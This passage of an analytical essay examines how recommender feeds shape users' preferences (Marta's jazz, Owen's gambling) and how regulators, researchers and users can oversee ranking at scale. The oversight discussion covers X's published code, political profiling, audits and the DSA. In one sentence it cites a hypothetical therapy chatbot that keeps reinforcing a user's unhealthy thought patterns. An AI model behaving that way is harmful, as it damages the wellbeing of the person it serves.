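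A feed can produce sour grapes, as it would if Marta's app stopped playing jazz and she decided that she had never much liked it. Owen's case is different. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation, for Elster, is an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unreachable. Owen instead acquired a new want through exposure, without having longed for anything he couldn't have. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes such cases as "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what its users want. Elster's question applies to both kinds of change, because in both the process being judged has produced the preferences that are supposed to justify it.

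One response is to count only some preferences. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. This distinction helps with Owen, who might stop betting if he understood the odds and could resist the urge. It helps less with Marta, who could know everything about both kinds of music and still prefer either one.

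### Second-order preferences

Brown judges feeds by their users' second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. This approach draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who describes an unwilling addict, acting on a desire he would rather not have, as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Brown also gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire.

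By this standard, a feed may change people's wants if they endorse the new ones. The change is welcome if Marta had been hoping to broaden her taste, but not if Owen hates being drawn to gambling. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would call Owen's new taste a "guilty pleasure", something he likes and wishes he didn't. People can also lack a taste they wish they had. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and a recipe app that brought this about would help its user. Ashton and Franklin object to the proposal by Carroll's team to penalise a recommender for every departure from "natural" preferences, because some users are glad of the shift.

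The main weakness of the standard is that second-order preferences can be shaped too. Suppose Owen's feed shows him professional gamblers who talk about discipline and courage, and he becomes proud of a pleasure he used to be ashamed of. The feed now meets the standard. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this loophole. They think second-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them.

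A company could close the loophole by using only the second-order preferences people had when they joined, but then nobody could change their mind. Carroll and colleagues call a similar problem "lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on what its user wants at the outset. If the user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if the user would have questioned them later.

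Second-order preferences can also be a bad guide from the start. Someone brought up to be ashamed of being gay may sincerely want not to be attracted to people of the same sex, and a feed that deferred to this wish would help suppress an attraction they might later accept. This is one reason to agree with Brown that authenticity involves self-understanding as well as acting on desires one endorses. On many subjects, people also have no second-order preference; Marta, for example, may never have wondered whether she wanted to like jazz.

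### Consent to being changed

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change someone's preferences could first ask whether the person was comfortable with that. Film ratings already do something similar by warning people about violence or sex before they watch. Ashton and Franklin add that people care about how their preferences are changed as well as what they become. A listener might be happy to learn about jazz from a playlist labelled as an introduction to it, but resent finding out that a music app had been slipping it in between pop songs.

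However, people may not understand what they are agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that change a person's core preferences and that nobody can fully imagine beforehand. Learning to like jazz rarely changes a person that much, but a gambling habit might. Owen could agree to see betting videos and know exactly what was in them without knowing what it is like to be unable to stop gambling. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a related "autonomy trap" in agreements to let companies train AI on personal data. People exercise their autonomy by consenting, but they may authorise systems that later limit their options or steer their choices in ways they could not have foreseen.

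The company may not know what it is asking permission for either. To ask Owen honestly, it would have to forecast what the videos will do to him, and even in simulations, researchers' forecasts made one ranker look much safer than it was. The company also can't ask about every post, but it could ask about a general direction, such as more jazz, and ask again after a few months. Letting people withdraw consent would protect Marta well if she got bored, but it would protect Owen less, because by the time he needed to withdraw he might no longer want to.

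### Closeness to life without the system

Another approach is to limit how far a system moves people from where they would otherwise have been. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, call this "bounded influence". They first define the gap that a system has opened up at time t:

Δ(t) = d( E[θ(t) under π], E[θ(t) under π₀] )

Here θ(t) stands for the user's preferences at time t, π for the ranking system and π₀ for a baseline, such as no system at all. E is the average over the ways things might turn out, and d is a measure of distance. The system must then meet two conditions:

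Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

B is a budget for total influence up to the final time T, and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose we measure Marta's preferences by the percentage of her listening time she would like to spend on jazz, which would stay at 10% without the app. We set the limits B and δ_max to 50 and 25 percentage points. All these numbers are invented.

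| Month | Without the app | With a fast feed | Gap | With a slower feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| **Total** | | | **60** | | **45** |

The fast feed exceeds the budget, although no single gap is above 25. The slower feed meets both conditions. But if Marta still wants 25% jazz in month 5, the slower feed's total rises to 60 and it fails too, even though she hasn't changed since month 3. A lasting taste adds to the total every month, so whether a feed passes depends on how many months the company counts.

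Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. It allows a jump from 10% to 35% in one month but not a climb to 40% over ten years. Averaging can also hide serious harm. Suppose a feed has a one-in-ten chance of raising Owen's interest in gambling from 10% to 90% in the first month, and otherwise doesn't change it. The average gap is 8 points each month, which adds up to 32 over four months, so the feed passes.

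The formula also ignores what the preference is for. If we replace "jazz" with "gambling" in the table, every verdict stays the same.

Choosing the baseline is the biggest problem. Suppose Owen's brother has started taking him to a casino, and without the feed his interest in gambling would rise by 10 points a month, from 10% to 50% after four months. A feed that kept him happy with model railways would put him 10, 20, 30 and then 40 points away from that baseline, which breaks both limits. A feed that increased his interest in gambling at that same rate would count as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path includes addiction, violence or discrimination. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor. That is sensible, but choosing a tutor already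 involves a judgement about what good influence is. Marta has no neutral baseline either, because without the app she might listen to the radio, where somebody else picks the songs.

Bounded influence is one of five constraints in the paper. Another is that a system should not make people more mistaken about the facts on which their preferences depend. This would rule out Owen's feed more reliably than any limit on how far his preferences can shift. If the feed shows him mostly winners, he will probably overestimate his own chances, and the feed will break the rule even if his tastes have barely changed.

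### Later approval

Perhaps shaping people's preferences is acceptable if they are glad of the change afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, that they should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this to mean that the person would approve of the nudge afterwards if they had all the evidence, plenty of time to think and no irrational habits of thought. The person judges the nudge as well as the outcome, so someone who now likes jazz could still disapprove of having been steered towards it.

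Later approval doesn't show that an influence was acceptable, because the influence may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues say that a system judged only by people's final preferences has "carte blanche" to influence them, since it can succeed by turning them into people who approve. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers to remain childless but would love an adopted child so much that they would be glad of the adoption afterwards. A test based on later approval would allow a government to nudge this person into adopting, which seems wrong. Excluding approval that rests on irrational thinking doesn't solve the problem, because loving one's child isn't irrational.

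Sometimes people's approval of an outcome doesn't show that it was better for them than the alternative. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, recognises that people may be content with the results of two different nudges, or may have later preferences that the nudge itself created. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, say that the "as judged by themselves" test has no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, since people might be happy either way. Marta might be equally happy with pop or jazz, but this hardly matters because neither outcome is bad.

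Pettigrew shows that asking people both before and after doesn't solve the problem. His example is again about parenthood, but the numbers fit Owen. Suppose Owen at first values a life with gambling at 128 and a life with model railways at 120. After taking up gambling, he values the gambling life at 12 and the railway life at 8. He prefers gambling both before and after, so he approves each time. Yet he has gone from a choice between two lives he valued highly to a life he hardly values, which is how some people describe addiction.

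Pettigrew solves this by combining the values of a person's present and future selves. If Owen gives three-quarters of the weight to his present self, gambling scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99. Railways score 120, because his values would not change if he kept to railways, so the test now gives the right answer.

Applied to feeds, though, this test could allow a company to create a harmful preference if the preference is strong enough. In Pettigrew's adoption example, the person values parenthood at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, and a childless life at 12. With the same weights, three quarters for the present self and a quarter for the future self, parenthood scores 38, so Pettigrew accepts the nudge. A feed that made Owen equally enthusiastic about gambling would also pass unless he gave his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. Pettigrew could reply that an addict's enthusiasm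 is not what the person really values, and people may also ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. But a company would have a strong incentive to treat the enthusiasm as what the person really values.

### Stakes and the chance to turn back

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious approach allows a system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. That rules out most abuse, but often the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing. The researchers are still fairly optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of which preferences count.

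In everyday life, people take more care when a mistake would be hard to undo. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) emphasises whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can leave, and remain able to revise their aims. These criteria give the most useful account of the difference between the two users. If Marta tires of jazz, she can go back to pop tomorrow and has lost nothing. Owen cannot get his money back, and his habit makes it harder for him to reconsider. We can object to what happened to him without claiming that jazz is a better pastime than gambling.

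### The case for shaping

A system that never changed anyone would have drawbacks too. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of blog posts, argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. Marta did not ask for jazz and could not have known that she would love it, so she would have missed out on it if her feed had given her only what she asked for.

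Brown makes the stronger claim that feeds can help people understand themselves. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose feed fills with posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people. Hao starts to wonder how much his bisexuality matters, and decides to explore it. The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that if we rely on algorithms to learn about our own minds, we stop making up our minds for ourselves. Brown replies that the feed prompts a question, which Hao answers himself rather than simply deferring to the feed.

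The prompt can also mislead. Brown's other example is Farah, a progressive Muslim living abroad who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her family. But the system may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. An explanation such as "Users like you enjoyed this" would not have helped her, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood.

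Giving users more control can make discoveries like that of Ellie House, a journalist whose Netflix recommendations helped her realise that she was bisexual, less likely. Brown proposes that the system tell users which groups they seem to resemble and ask whether they want more of what those groups like. Users could still be surprised by what they learn, and they would decide what to do about it.

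### The paternalism objection

Suppose the company notices what is happening to Owen and starts steering him back towards trains. Critics would call this paternalism, because the company has decided what he ought to want. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes a recommender that guides people towards more enriching items. The paper argues that such a system only uncovers preferences that temptation had hidden, rather than imposing a morality of its own, and that users could choose at the outset between it and a system based on engagement.

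Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalists, who help people achieve the aims they already have, from ends paternalists, who replace those aims with better ones. Hiding gambling videos from Owen because he has asked for help quitting is at most means paternalism. Recommending jazz to Marta because the designers think pop is trash is ends paternalism, and is much harder to defend.

The two are not always easy to separate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a record of preferences cannot show which ones come from addiction or social pressure and which reflect a person's values. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this with second-order preferences or with "laundered" preferences, here meaning preferences cleaned of biases, which is almost the opposite of preference laundering. But someone still has to judge what counts as a bias or as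 full information, and that judgement has to come from outside the preferences themselves. Pettigrew raises the same difficulty about pensions. A nudge to save £200 a month instead of £140 helps people achieve their own aims only if caring much less about one's future self is a mistake, and theorists disagree about whether it is. Owen, for example, might say that he prefers exciting evenings now to savings at 65.

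Engagement ranking does not avoid such judgements, because it treats whatever holds Owen's attention as what he should get. Putting the matter to a vote would not avoid them either, since *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that somebody must still choose what people vote on. The objection is therefore most convincing against corrections that are secret or that users cannot refuse. Letting users choose a system at the outset would answer much of it, but Brown notes that many users ignore the controls they already have, so most would probably keep the default. The company must therefore defend whichever default it picks. Its choice is easiest to defend when it follows limits that users have set for themselves, because it then needs no theory of the good life and has less opportunity to confuse their interests with its own.

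### Duties to children

All four standards work badly for young children. A six-year-old has few second-order preferences and cannot give informed consent. We cannot compare the child's preferences with those they would have developed without influence, because somebody has to raise the child. Later approval is weak evidence that the shaping was acceptable, since most people approve of at least some of what they were raised to like.

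Few people think adults should leave children's preferences alone. Kanwal and Tran trace the case for shaping them back to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desires through habit, and note that modern institutions deliberately teach fairness, tolerance and self-control. Whether this shaping is acceptable depends on who does it, for what purpose, and who can hold them to account. Parents can ask a teacher why the class is reading a certain book. A feed trained to maximise viewing time has no educational purpose, and neither the child nor the parents can easily find out why it showed a particular video.

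Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a baseline for education, and the same standard would be a good one for children's feeds generally. A conscientious tutor might well introduce a child to jazz, but would not show a child videos of people winning on slot machines, even if the child would probably find them anyway.

Teenagers are a harder case. According to Meta's internal presentation and research that Kanwal and Tran review, novelty and approval matter especially to teenagers, so their clicks are probably an even worse guide than adults' clicks to what they would endorse on reflection. But they also have views of their own, and their parents' consent is not always enough to protect their interests. For example, a parent with full control over a feed could keep a gay teenager from finding out that other people feel the same way.

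Kanwal and Tran propose that when it is unclear what someone really wants, a recommendation system should keep that person's options open. This suits teenagers particularly well, because they are often unsure what they want. A feed that followed this rule would offer a 14-year-old a wide range of interests and narrow that range slowly, however long the child lingered on one of them. It would also exclude gambling entirely, even if the child or a parent had agreed to it.

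## Whether people can understand and oversee ranking at machine scale

A rule about what feeds may do to people helps little unless someone can tell whether a feed follows it. A user may want to know why a particular post appeared. Engineers need to predict how the whole system will behave when they change part of it. Regulators and researchers need to check what the system does and, if necessary, get it changed. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others, because a company could honestly explain every recommendation to every user and still not notice that its system was introducing children to abusers.

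### Why nobody can review every decision

At the start of 2023, Instagram had roughly ten models running on graphics processors, and staff released and monitored them by hand, according to @Scale, an engineering conference series. By May 2025, Instagram's recommendations used over 1,000 machine-learning models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of model, but the number grew so fast that engineers had to build a register of their models and new tools to monitor them. Individual models have grown too. Meta (2026) describes a system for ranking advertisements that can run models with about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

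These models make an enormous number of decisions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts each time someone opens the "For You" feed. Meta's *Powered by AI*, from around 2019, reported that Instagram's Explore page alone made 90 million predictions a second.

Platforms make far fewer moderation decisions than ranking decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they must file a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict something. In September 2026, the European Commission counted 3,804,771,378 of these over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Many have little to do with speech. *DSA Transparency Database*, a separate compilation of the same records, notes that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

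Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each decision and works eight hours a day, every day. That is 960 decisions a day.

| | Decisions a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation decisions reported in the EU, 2026 | 21.1 million | 22,000 |
| Predictions on Instagram's Explore page, around 2019 | 7.8 trillion | 8.1 billion |

Reviewing every moderation decision would be expensive but possible, whereas reviewing every prediction made by one part of one app, as it was seven years ago, would take nearly everyone alive. A single recommendation involves many predictions, but even if each reviewer could handle 100 at once, the job would take 81 million people.

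Reviewing recommendations one at a time can also miss problems that appear only across many of them. A reviewer who saw Instagram suggest one teenager's account to one adult would usually have no reason to object. Meta's staff found the problem by counting how many of the accounts recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers.

### What people can oversee instead

People can argue about a system's objectives without examining individual decisions. Anyone can ask whether a comment should count for more than a like, and a board or a regulator can demand an answer. Kuaishou's software, however, picks new weights at every request, so a list of them would be out of date within a second. Overseers would instead need to examine the reward, which engineers chose and which favours bringing users back sooner.

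Reviewers can also check a random sample. If 1% of the videos recommended to teenagers promote self-harm, a sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. One person could review that sample in about ten and a half days, and the estimate would be about as precise for a trillion recommendations as for a billion. Random samples are bad at finding rare harms. A harm that affects one recommendation in a million would probably not appear in the sample, even though it would occur a thousand times a day on a platform that makes a billion daily recommendations. Reviewers need complaints and targeted searches to find such cases.

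Nobody works out on paper what 1,000 interacting models will do after a change, so engineers rely mostly on A/B tests. These tests predict the outcomes engineers measure, over the period they measure them, but little else. A company that tests for two weeks and records only engagement won't find out how a ranker affects sleep or political hostility over a year. Keeping a small random group on a different feed for years, as Twitter did with its chronological group, helps detect slow effects. Outsiders could oversee a good deal by requiring companies to keep such a group and deciding what to measure in it.

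### How a system learns politics without being told

It is hard to tell from a system's inputs whether it sorts people by politics, as Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) show in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*. They studied about 40,000 French Twitter users whose left-right positions other researchers had estimated from the politicians they followed. They trained a recommender using only a table, built from 23.5 million of these users' tweets, of how often each user had linked to each of 426,014 websites. The recommender had no information about anyone's politics, age or gender.

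The method, matrix factorization, gives every user and every website a short list of numbers. If R is the table of links, P holds the users' numbers and Q the websites', training looks for values that make

R ≈ P × Qᵀ

To score a website for a user, the system multiplies each of the user's numbers by the website's matching number and adds up the results. In an invented example, a user has the numbers (0.9, 0.1), one newspaper has (0.8, 0.1) and another has (0.1, 0.8). The first newspaper scores 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73 and the second 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, so the system recommends the first.

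Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers. Left-wing users tend to link to the same websites as each other, and so do right-wing users, so the easiest way to reproduce the table is to give people with similar politics similar numbers. Faverjon and colleagues found that the trained system had ordered its users from left to right politically, and that age and gender did not explain this ordering. An engineer checking the inputs for political data would have found none.

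The result comes from a simple recommender and from people interested enough in politics to follow several politicians. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, looked for the same result in X's real system. From January 2023 to May 2024, 682 French volunteers ran a browser extension that recorded over 2.5 million "Who to follow" suggestions. The researchers couldn't see the numbers X had assigned to each account, so they estimated the 256 numbers per account that best explained the suggestions.

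They then searched for the direction in this space that best matched people's politics. Positions along it correlated at 0.887 with left-right positions, compared with 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. Picking the best of so many directions inflates the correlation, but with 8,249 accounts whose politics were known, chance alone would produce only about 0.18. A more serious limitation is that the reconstruction is approximate. Given one account that X had suggested and one that it hadn't, the reconstruction would correctly identify the suggested one about 70% of the time.

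EU data protection law generally forbids processing people's political opinions without explicit consent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that their findings blur the line between profiling people on purpose and doing so as a side effect. For oversight, the more useful result is that researchers could detect the political pattern. Both teams also tried weakening it and measured how this changed the relevance and diversity of the recommendations. People can therefore test for a property that no engineer put in, if they think to look for it and can get the data.

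### What X's published code reveals

Condom-Tibau and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a platform can be opaque. Infrastructure opacity means that outsiders cannot change the system. Data opacity means that they cannot observe what it showed people or how people responded. Epistemic opacity means that they do not know how the system produces its results. X has published more of its ranking code than any other large platform, which makes it a good test of how much code alone can help.

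Code audits of feeds are very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms in which only one inspected source code, and that one examined news apps. They audited the version of its feed code that X published in September 2025, about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it. In 13 places, they had to stop because the trail led outside the published files.

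| What an outsider can see | Example from X's 2025 code |
|---|---|
| The rule and its values | Posts must be less than 48 hours old |
| The rule, but not the values in use | 30 ranking weights, all set to 0 in the public version |
| Only that the code calls another system | The model that predicts users' responses |
| Only a name | The list of "evergreen" content that gets extra chances to appear |

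If the weights were really zero, every post would score zero, so the real values must come from elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer also traced how the code would score a hypothetical reply from a paying subscriber in the feed of a user who does not follow that subscriber. The code multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the user does not follow the subscriber, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. But X can override both multipliers, and the model that produces the original score is not in the release.

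Published code can also mislead. X left old components in its code that nothing uses any more, with 36 settings that looked like dead ends until the researchers checked whether the current feed could reach them. A critic who skipped that check might accuse X of something it had stopped doing.

The 2023 code openly multiplied the scores of subscribers with paid checkmarks. By 2025 the multiplier no longer ran, but the subscription status of a post's author had become an input to the ranking model. The model may reward, penalise or ignore that status, and people reading the code cannot tell which. Leibniz-HBI similarly argues that in the January 2026 version, biases once visible in the source code are now inside the trained model. The institute also asserts that the model favours right-wing populists because their posts attract so many reactions. That is plausible, but it needs evidence about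 what the model does.

Political classification is another case where the most visible part of the code may matter least. The 2025 code can have Grok label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this is only for tracking statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used the label for ranking. The "Who to follow" system appears to have placed accounts on a left-right scale without any label, so someone searching the code for the word "political" would find the Grok labels but miss this scale.

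That audit did not cover the rewritten system that X began publishing in January 2026. Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The newsletter Machine Learning at Scale explained that an update in May included a small trained model, so outsiders could run the ranking process from start to finish. The August release added filters, model settings and the weights that had been missing.

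The weights are an improvement. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses them to report that X had cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0, and tests the new values in its own reconstruction of X's earlier system. But according to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, the August release still left out the live model's trained parameters, the instructions given to the language model that labels posts, the advertising auction and the record of who follows whom. Running the small model therefore may not show how the live one ranks posts. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the published code.

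The releases have therefore reduced epistemic opacity a good deal but data opacity very little. X has said that its engineers will consider improvements to the system that outsiders submit, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but the company decides which to accept.

### Can users tell why a post appeared?

In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know that software filtered their feeds. Awareness of the filtering has probably grown since, but in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American Facebook users said they did not understand why certain posts appeared in their feed. When Piccardi's team changed people's X feeds in 2024, about three-quarters noticed no difference.

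A full explanation of a ranking would not help most people. Anyone can understand that the angry post about the bus routes came first because the system predicted many comments and shares and gave them large weights. But the model's prediction of a 12% chance of a comment depends on millions of parameters and a long history of other people's behaviour. Any explanation that fits on a screen has to leave out nearly all of this, and the company chooses what to leave out. In 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues found that Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular advertisements were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Even when an advertiser had combined several characteristics to target someone, the explanation mentioned at most one, usually the most common.

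The most useful explanations are probably those a user can test. Someone told "You would see fewer of these if you cleared last night's viewing history" can clear it and check whether that is true. X's new "Under the Hood" page lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month download a file that shows whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts. This may help an author who suspects that X is hiding their work, but it does not explain why a post is at the top of a reader's feed.

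### Do feed controls work?

Explanations matter less if people can change what they get, but many don't try. In Gauthier's sample of American X users, 24% had chosen the chronological feed, although switching takes one tap. The high take-up of screen-time limits in the digital addiction experiment suggests that people use controls more when someone guides them through the process.

Some user controls also have little effect. In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested YouTube's controls using data from 22,722 volunteers. Pressing "Don't recommend channel" prevented about 43% of unwanted recommendations of similar videos, and "Not interested" prevented about 11%. YouTube may have improved the buttons since. On X, the effect of pressing "not interested" depends on how quickly the model learns from each press.

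Researchers are trying out more direct controls on the social network Bluesky. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) shows a person's interests as points on a map. Moving the cursor towards a point brings in more posts of that kind, and a slider sets how much the person's general taste affects the result. One participant liked being able to let a niche interest appear only occasionally. Another, who was looking for something specific, could hardly tell the difference between nearby positions on the map. Only five people tested it, all researchers in human-computer interaction, for 15 minutes each. The test shows that such a control can be built, but not that people would use it in everyday life, when they may be tired.

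Another limit of user controls is that they help only with posts a user recognises as unwanted. Someone whose feed has gradually made them more hostile to the opposing political party may be happy with the feed and see no reason to adjust it.

### Human reviewers as a safeguard

Laws often require a person to check automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article and concluded that they rest on a mistaken assumption, because people frequently fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong and sometimes override it when it is right. Green thinks a nominal human check can make matters worse by making a faulty system look safe and giving the organisation someone to blame. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

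Later evidence mostly supports him. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When the AI alone did better than people alone, adding a person tended to lower performance.

Appeals against moderation decisions look more encouraging. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. That was 30% of the 165 million appeals made through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not leave these complaints entirely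 to software. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

These percentages are not error rates, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case. They also don't refute Green. The reviewer on an appeal starts with a specific objection from someone who knows the facts, whereas nothing points out the bad decisions to a person who approves an algorithm's output all day. Review seems to work better when someone affected has already pointed to a possible mistake.

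Notice and explanation are hard to arrange for ranking. If a platform removes a post, the user will notice, and EU law entitles them to reasons, but if it ranks the post nine-hundredth in most people's feeds, the user gets no notice and usually has no idea where a fairer system would have put it.

### Does legitimacy require understanding?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that a public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand its reasons. He thinks algorithms threaten this legitimacy, even when their decisions are good, because they increasingly make or shape public decisions in ways that people cannot follow. Danaher considers banning such systems, but expects their benefits to make a ban unattractive. He also doubts that transparency or human review will do enough to help people follow how the decisions are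 made.

Danaher was writing mainly about governments, and a feed is a company's product. Newspaper editors choose the front page without the public, and few people call that illegitimate. But all readers of a newspaper see the same front page, so critics can point to it, while each user sees a different feed and only the company can see them all. If a few companies decide which political news reaches most voters, Danaher's worry applies to them too, though it is weaker for a music app.

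One reply is that institutions already govern things no individual understands. Nobody knows every part of an airliner or a national power grid. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without knowing for certain how it relieves pain, because trials had shown that it worked and what dose was dangerous. Regulators can likewise test what a feed does without understanding how it ranks items. On this view, engineers, auditors, researchers and courts can each understand part of the system, and the public needs good reasons to trust the arrangement more than it needs to understand the model.

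The reply is a good answer to the claim that oversight is impossible, but the comparison also shows what oversight requires. A drug company has to give the regulator its trial results before it can sell the drug. Air accident investigators get the flight recorder, and authorities can ground the plane. A crash is also easier to notice than a feed that slightly worsens millions of people's sleep. And companies constantly retrain and adjust their rankers, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. Banks are a less comforting precedent, because before the 2008 financial crisis regulators let large banks use their own risk models to work out how much capital they needed, and the models badly underestimated the danger.

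The reply also addresses only half of Danaher's argument, the half about understanding. Institutions can understand ranking on the public's behalf, but people take part only if someone consults them about its goals.

### Audits and data access in the EU

The Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to build such institutions for feeds. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks, explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language, and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. They must also pay for an independent audit each year.

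An audit of this kind mostly checks whether a company has met its legal duties. A company can have a well-documented process for assessing risk and still run a feed that harms people. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a risk of what Meßmer and Degeling, quoted by Bekavac and Mayer, call "audit-washing". This is more likely when auditors have no agreed method for testing a recommender.

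Official judgements of the results have been inconsistent. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes an EU report that lists many serious risks but concludes that the platforms' countermeasures are effective. The news agency calls the report's conclusions "accommodating", and they are hard to reconcile with the Commission's preliminary view that TikTok has done too little about its addictive design. The TikTok findings deserve more weight than the report's general verdict because they concern particular features and draw on evidence about how people use them.

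Access for independent researchers could provide a better check. The law entitles them to data already public on a platform, and lets approved researchers request internal data needed to study the largest risks. Companies have resisted sharing even public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to it, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access.

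The law neither mentions source code nor rules out requests for it. Researchers could use Bekavac and Mayer's dead ends as a list of what to ask for. For example, to test whether paying for a checkmark still increases reach, X could score the same set of posts twice, once with the author marked as a subscriber and once without. Comparing the scores would settle what could not be determined from 615,000 lines of code. Researchers would not need the whole model, and the results would reveal very little that a competitor could use. Companies have a stronger case for refusing to publish the exact thresholds of their spam filters, because spammers would read them too, but they could show them to approved researchers in confidence.

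Language models will make ranking harder to audit in some ways. If Grok labels a post as spam, an auditor who runs Grok again on the same post may get a different answer. X's 2025 code stores one set of labels per post, so auditors would need those stored labels as well as the model and its instructions.

### Experiments on open platforms

Bluesky avoids part of the access problem because it runs on the AT Protocol, a shared set of technical rules that separates people's accounts and posts from the software that ranks and displays them. An outsider can write a new feed, app or moderation service, and people can use it without leaving the network or losing their followers. Researchers can therefore intervene without asking the company to alter its servers. Condom-Tibau and colleagues report that early projects have tried different feeds during major political events and modified an app to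 reduce emotional manipulation.

DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, introduce MySky, a tool that lets anyone with a Bluesky account look inside their feed and change how it works. Renée DiResta built it with Jonathan Stray, who led the six-month experiment with alternative rankings. DiResta and Kramer also point out that Meta had said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, then agreed to new limits for teenagers when most of the states sued it.

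An open network lets users who dislike a ranking switch to another, which explanations and audits do not. It also creates more rankers to oversee. Users who install a stranger's feed have to trust that stranger, who may have fewer staff and less to lose than Meta. And people who choose their own feeds on Bluesky are unlikely to be typical of those who open TikTok and watch whatever comes first. Experiments on Bluesky can show that a different ranking is workable and how it affects the people who try it. Learning how it would affect everyone else still requires the large platforms to run the test, either by choice or because a regulator makes them.
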